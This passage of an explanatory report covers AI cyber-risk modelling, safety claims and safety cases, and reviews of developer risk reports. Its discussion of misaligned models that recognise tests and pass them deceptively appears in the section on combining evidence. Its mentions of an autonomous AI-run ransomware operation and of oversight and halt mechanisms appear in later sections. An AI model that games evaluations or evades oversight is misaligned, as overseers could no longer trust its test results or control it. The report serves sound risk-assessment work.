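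| Ransom per success, counting victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year. The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. It would be 0.1% if every step were at the low end of its range and 43% if every step were at the high end.

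Most of these figures are not in any database. The modellers arrived at ten groups by starting with an assumed 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They then multiplied by their estimates of the shares that were big enough, targeted companies of this size, both locked and stole data, and broke in by the route in the scenario. Three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the modellers chose 200. The 350 comes from assuming that 10% of attempts succeed, and the model's own success rate of 6.4% would have given about 550.

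As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the implied ransom income up to all affiliates and got $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The figures are close, but the scaling assumes that all affiliates earn about the same.

An expert also reviewed each baseline. To test these reviews, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is good evidence that he would catch a glaring error, but weaker evidence that the figures he accepted are accurate, because seeing a proposed number can shift a reviewer's own estimate towards it.

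### From a benchmark score to a step

The modellers considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which hackers compete to find hidden text. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both still had many unsolved tasks, and the modellers could rank them by difficulty. They assigned each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

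They then had to convert a score into a position in the difficulty ranking. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so in the model the agent can solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

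Experts estimated the value of each factor on the assumption that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve and that the criminals had full use of that AI. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks each. After a discussion led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction, the experts made all their estimates again.

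### Nine experts and a language model

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine were a convenience sample and worked on only the ransomware scenario.

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of a ransom, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some of the disagreement was about how crime works. Several experts thought AI would bring in new groups, while others argued that AI doesn't lower the main barrier, which is getting accepted by the gangs that supply ransomware. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at getting victims to pay.

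Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's have some reason to give wide ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group average and range width averaged only 0.38, varying from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Since a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, the modellers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. It played five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates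 of AI's effect, so it is unknown whether the model made a similar error there.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected annual losses. Each run uses only one expert so that a pessimist's estimates for some factors don't offset an optimist's estimates for others.

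The most detailed published results for the ransomware scenario come from the language model's estimates. These are the most likely values for each factor, multiplied together:

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
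| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| **Loss per year** | **$100 million** | **$260 million** | **$590 million** |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies losses by about 2.5, and most of the increase comes from a higher chance of success. The comparison is rough because the first column contains inputs to the model, while the others contain the peaks of simulated distributions.

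The full simulation gives a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year for the AI of October 2025, a factor of about 200. Its most likely value is $103 million. This isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because when a few very high outcomes stretch a distribution, its peak can be far below the product of the most likely inputs. The similarity of the two numbers therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

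No single factor consistently accounted for the increase across the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase from the AI of October 2025. Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's output suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the model's tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline.

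Narrowing the range of an estimate can lower expected losses even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the mean drops to 10. Expected losses then fall by about a quarter, although nobody has given a reason to expect less crime.

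Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They recommend using the risk models for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Even those comparisons are reliable only if the language model makes similar errors in every scenario.

### Whether puzzles predict attacks

A ransomware attack involves work that neither benchmark tests. The modellers used Cybench for the ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the criminals can lock the files. They concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. They also had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, which is central to the phishing scenario.

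The argument for using benchmarks in these models is that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Uplift trials measure the effect of AI more directly, but nobody could run one on state spies, and such trials cover only existing AI. A benchmark lets experts give estimates for systems nobody has built yet. That is an advantage, but the result is still an expert's opinion about what a score means, and a more precise score won't make that opinion more accurate.

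The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The best Cybench score rose from about 20% in February 2025 to 55% by October. At that pace, AI would have solved every Cybench task before the end of 2026. The top BountyBench score was only 12.5%, but its public ranking had no results for newer models, so Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimated what AI could already do in October 2025. The October 2025 column now describes systems more than a year old.

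Once an AI can solve the hardest task in the risk model, a stronger successor gets the same risk estimate. The modellers would need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates to tell the two apart.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying average chances gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. In the four-step example, suppose each step works 75% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences and 25% of the time against the half with strong ones. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, but the whole attack succeeds against 31.6% of the companies with weak defences and 0.4% of those with strong ones. That is 16% overall, more than twice the 6.25% from multiplying the averages.

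Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts to assume that the earlier steps have worked. A company that has already failed to stop one step is more likely to be weak. In this example, the right answers would be 50%, 62.5%, 70% and 73%, which multiply to the correct 16%. The method is sound if experts adjust their answers this way, but this is hard to do mentally, and the baseline figures came from separate statistics and judgements about each step.

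The model also treats the number of criminals as independent of their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues accept that better odds should attract more of them. Omitting this link would make the estimated effect of AI too low, unless the experts had already allowed for it when they estimated the number of groups.

### Defenders and missing scenarios

The nine models leave out any improvement in defences in response to AI. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say the models could include defenders later. Including them could change the results a lot. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the four steps from 50% to 75%, and better defences brought it back down to 60%, the attack would succeed about twice as often as before AI instead of five times as often.

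The models also assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI. The modellers could multiply by the chance of getting past its safeguards, but they left this factor out because people still regularly get past them. Both choices raise the estimates.

Other choices lower the risk estimates. The experts estimated average losses, and Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the total when a few rare disasters account for much of the harm. The nine scenarios also can't be added up to give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, because the methodology's examples of attackers, targets and methods make 560 combinations, and the modellers favoured those that were already common.

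The modellers argued that entirely new kinds of attack would probably make up little of the risk over the following 12 months. At least one has since appeared. The insurer Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) describes a ransomware operation, documented by the security company Sysdig, that ran from scouting the target to destroying its data without a human operator. None of the modellers' nine scenarios has an AI as the attacker. But Resilience also reports that the biggest AI attacks of the first half of 2026 didn't affect its claims. This fits the modellers' expectation, at least for one insurer's customers.

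The problem is worse for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while biology experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline, but is little help in estimating how much AI would raise it.

### Later work and tests of the forecasts

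*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes an alternative based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Murray and colleagues also draw their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but theirs contain only enough information to calculate the overall chance of success. Analysts could use a fuller network to update the estimates for every step when, for example, investigators learn how often one step fails, but it would need many more estimates from experts.

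Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who include several of the December 2025 modellers, compare the two approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. They write that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it means. They still list validation as an open problem, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the nine forecasts.

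If a model predicts ten times the damage but yearly losses don't change, Murray and colleagues would treat that as significant evidence that the model is wrong. They also plan to publish predictions before the results of uplift trials come out. They expect a visible rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, but in the language model's estimates, the most likely number of attempts rises only from 215 to 250, which would be hard to see in crime statistics.

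### Incident data from 2026

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Resilience had already found that AI was making old methods, especially phishing, much more effective. Both reports are consistent with the direction of the forecasts, and the models predicted the largest early increase in phishing. But a rise would be expected whether losses were forecast to double or to increase tenfold, so the reports do little to show which forecast is more accurate.

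The forecasts also have no dates. They compare a world without AI to one in which every criminal in the scenario makes full use of it, without predicting how long adoption will take. A rise in harm in autumn 2026 could therefore reflect newer AI, or criminals starting to use capabilities that AI already had in 2025.

Each scenario is also too narrow to show up in general statistics. In the ransomware example, the AI of October 2025 adds about 150 successful attacks a year. According to figures that the modellers cite, ransomware gangs claimed 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025, so total attacks would rise by only about 2% even if the forecast were right. Losses fluctuate far more than that even without AI. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

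To calculate a rate, an assessor would need to know how many attacks criminals attempted, how many used AI, and how many would have succeeded without it. Victims don't notice some failed attacks and don't report some successful ones. Investigators often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a message or a piece of code. A count of AI-assisted attacks can therefore rise because criminals carry out more of them or because investigators get better at recognising them.

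Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, their users had turned to AI for all 14 types of activity in a standard catalogue of attack methods, which the modellers also used to define their steps. This confirms that criminals try to use AI throughout an attack. The study can't be used to calculate a rate of completed attacks, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and a ban doesn't show that the user completed an attack.

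GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests tracking more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples and discussions of AI tools on criminal forums. These would help show when criminals adopt AI, which the models leave out. To test the predicted losses, researchers would also need consistent records of attempted and successful attacks of each type, from before and after criminals adopted AI.

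## Assembling and reviewing the final claim

After the tests, corrections and risk models, somebody has to write a sentence that a regulator or a customer can act on. It should be specific enough that later events could show it was wrong.

### What a claim must specify

An invented example is a pharmacy chain whose AI assistant answers questions about medicines. A defensible claim about it has six parts:

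| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | The assistant recommends a dose above the safe maximum |
| Unit of exposure | One conversation about medication |
| Population and period | British customers using version 4.2, January to March |
| Bound and confidence | At most 6 in 10,000 conversations, at 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The grader catches 80% of such errors, and the rate in real use is at most five times the rate in the tests |
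| What would void it | A new model version, changed instructions to the model, or a launch in another country |

Kaur's reporting template for red-team tests covers much of this, but a claim about harm also needs a stated time period and a list of changes that would make it no longer valid.

Published claims often leave out several parts. One example is Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose its testers ran 40 independent campaigns of up to 50 hours each, both invented numbers. The same evidence would then support this version:

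> In 40 independent campaigns of up to 50 hours each, professional testers found no critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1 with its public safeguards on. If later attackers have similar skills, time and methods, at most 7.2% of their campaigns will find one (95% confidence). This bound does not cover longer campaigns or changed safeguards.

The longer version is less reassuring, although the evidence is the same. If 1,000 such attackers tried, 72 successes would be consistent with the bound.

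Other claims state the level of risk only in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. No test can yet support a precise number for such a risk, so words may be the honest choice. But readers still need to know what range of probabilities the words cover.

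### One claim from start to finish

All the numbers in the pharmacy example are invented. The pharmacy's assistant handles 200,000 conversations about medication a month. Before releasing a new version, testers draw 30,000 conversations at random from recent records and have the new version write the replies. The grader finds no dangerous doses in those replies.

| Step | Calculation | Upper bound per conversation |
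|---|---|---|
| No failures in 30,000 conversations | 3 / 30,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The grader catches only 80% of failures | 10⁻⁴ / 0.8 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Real use may be five times worse | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ × 5 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

The grader's 80% sensitivity is an estimate. If the testers planted 100 known errors and the grader caught 80, its true sensitivity could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence, which would raise the final bound to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence, because either could be wrong.

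The factor of five is an assumption. Most of OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were accurate to within a factor of five, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. An error that large would put the pharmacy's bound at 2.6 × 10⁻³.

At a rate of 6.25 × 10⁻⁴, the assistant would recommend 125 dangerous doses a month. If only 1 in 100 of those doses harmed a customer, because most people also read the label, we would expect 1.25 harms a month.

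So far, the calculation has treated the assumptions as certain. Suppose the assessor has a 5% doubt about them, perhaps because the grader might miss one kind of error. The conservative Bayesian bound is x + y − xy, where x is the doubt and y is the bound from the tests. The chance of failure in the next conversation is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.000625 − 0.00003, or about 5.1%, which is about 80 times the bound from the tests.

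This worst case has the assistant failing in every conversation if the assumptions are wrong, and the pharmacy would soon notice that. A failure rate of 1% might go unnoticed for much longer. With that rate in place of 100%, the expected number of dangerous doses is

0.95 × 125 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 219 a month.

The 5% doubt accounts for 100 of these. Ten times as many clean tests would reduce the total to 112, but no amount of the same testing could bring it below 100. To do that, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt, for example by having pharmacists read a sample of real conversations.

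### How a safety case combines different kinds of evidence

The pharmacy's claim uses planted errors to measure the grader's error rate, past forecasts to choose the factor of five, and medical knowledge to estimate how often a wrong dose does harm. A safety case uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and so doesn't have to combine different kinds of evidence into a single number.

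The main claim is true only if every smaller claim it depends on is true. Suppose there are four: the test conversations resemble real ones, the grader catches 80% of errors, the version on sale is the one that was tested, and few wrong doses cause harm. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the work that precedes such an argument in traditional engineering. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Simplified, the process for a system such as an autopilot has eight steps:

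1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do there.
3. Look for hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Assemble the safety case.

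According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5, and sometimes to mistakes in earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function whose developers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

Benchmark scores mostly provide evidence for step 7. If nobody at the pharmacy had listed dangerous drug combinations as a hazard, the grader wouldn't look for them, and all 30,000 conversations could still pass.

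The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know every product that will use it, which makes the first five steps hard and leaves them to the companies that build those products. Steps 6 and 7 are also hard, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Similarly, a model developer can report how often its model recommends wrong doses under stated conditions, but the pharmacy has to work out how often customers come to harm.

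When engineers can't be sure of one component, they add another to compensate, like the simple monitor that Zhao and colleagues suggest for driverless cars. The pharmacy could add a conventional program that checks every dose against a table of maximum doses before the customer sees it.

### When several sources are worth little more than one

A safety case may also offer several reasons to believe the same thing. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground taken separately.

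Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but an assessor can't simply multiply the probabilities. If two reviewers both thought there was a 10% chance of a problem before they began, and both still think so afterwards, neither has found any evidence. The chance is still 10%, but multiplying their answers would give 1%.

Likelihood ratios multiply if the sources of evidence are independent. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and a misaligned one passes a third of the time. One pass then divides the odds of misalignment by 3, and four independent passes divide them by 81.

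Now suppose 20% of misaligned models recognise all such tests and pass them, while the rest pass each one a sixth of the time. A misaligned model still has a one in three chance of passing any single test (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6). But its chance of passing all four is just over 20%, so four passes cut the odds that a model is misaligned only about fivefold. Passing a hundred more tests of this kind would barely reduce those odds further, though passing a different kind of test that these models couldn't recognise could reduce them a lot.

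Anthropic says in its report's list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, its current alignment assessment could be too favourable. Its experience with earlier models could also be too favourable, to the extent that it came from similar tests.

### What reviews of benchmarks found

The benchmarks in a safety case often share the same gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only kinds of harm that the designers had already identified, using fixed triggers. Another 33 searched for new ways to cause a known kind of harm. Five dealt with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as inputs that differ from the training data. Only two looked for harms that nobody had anticipated. Combining ten benchmarks from the first group may therefore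 do little to reduce an assessor's doubt about unforeseen failures.

Severity is often missing too. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those had a principled basis for them. For most of the others, an assessor has to look elsewhere to learn whether a failure was an offensive joke or a dangerous instruction. Yu and colleagues also recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because "probability" suggests that the result applies beyond the test.

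*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks to identify 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who use it to make decisions, and 196 precautions against them. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each of the 57 a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. Precautions reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the fall in severity × likelihood.

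For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may tune their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, limits on-demand testing, which they estimate makes such tuning 70% less likely, so it gets 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit and gets no points.

All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas: how much they cover, how easy they are to understand, how consistent their results are, how correct their results are, and how long they stay useful. BenchRisk scores depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The formula also treats precautions as independent, so two that each halve a risk's likelihood together cut it to a quarter. BenchRisk measures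 the precautions designers have taken, so a benchmark with a high score could still predict real harm poorly.

### Borrowed terms

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but have redefined them until little of the original discipline is left. They call this "safety revisionism" and are mainly concerned with military uses of AI.

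Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let others decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies now do both. The pharmacy's calculation does not determine whether 125 dangerous doses a month would be acceptable.

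Bloomfield and Rushby made a related complaint in 2024, that the corporate and national frameworks they examined relied on weak methods such as red teaming and didn't mention independent guards or several layers of defence. The frameworks' remedy for problems found in testing was to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They made a partial exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to use formal methods to give quantitative guarantees, but found that it covered only three of their eight steps.

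OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, concedes part of the criticism. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It still wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the traditional process is hard to apply to a model whose uses nobody knows in advance.

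Because of these difficulties, a safety case for an AI model is weaker than one for an aircraft. The objection about who sets the limits still applies, because a government could decide how much risk to accept without knowing how neural networks work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers can agree with a conclusion but find the evidence for it too weak. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, published such a verdict on Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

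Part of the evidence was a survey about how the model was used inside Anthropic. METR criticised its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

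In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's argument about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

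They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of what the models could not yet do and less because of safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model could therefore void the claim even if Anthropic kept every safeguard in place.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

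METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The extra access gave METR a firmer basis for its opinion, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

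In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra also thinks it is too early to concentrate on auditing safety cases, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods of measurement. Cotra would instead have outside investigators form hypotheses and look for evidence, as in other sciences. The objection to auditing is much weaker for a claim like the pharmacy's, because people can recognise the harmful event and count how often it happens.

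### What developers and regulators require

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's new safety cases and two reviews it now requires, one before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and another before release. It also describes several layers of defence, which Bloomfield and Rushby had found missing from earlier frameworks. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

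The 35-second figure is useful evidence because testers can check it. To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how likely OpenAI is to notice a problem, how long it would take to give the order, and how much damage a model could do in that time. If noticing took an hour, cutting the 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference.

The law determines some of what companies must assess. OpenAI's frontier governance framework covers catastrophic risks under California's law on frontier AI and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Its assessments apply to models the company has released and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

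The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, in either words or numbers. A developer can therefore rate a harm as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, without giving a unit of exposure, an upper bound or a confidence level.
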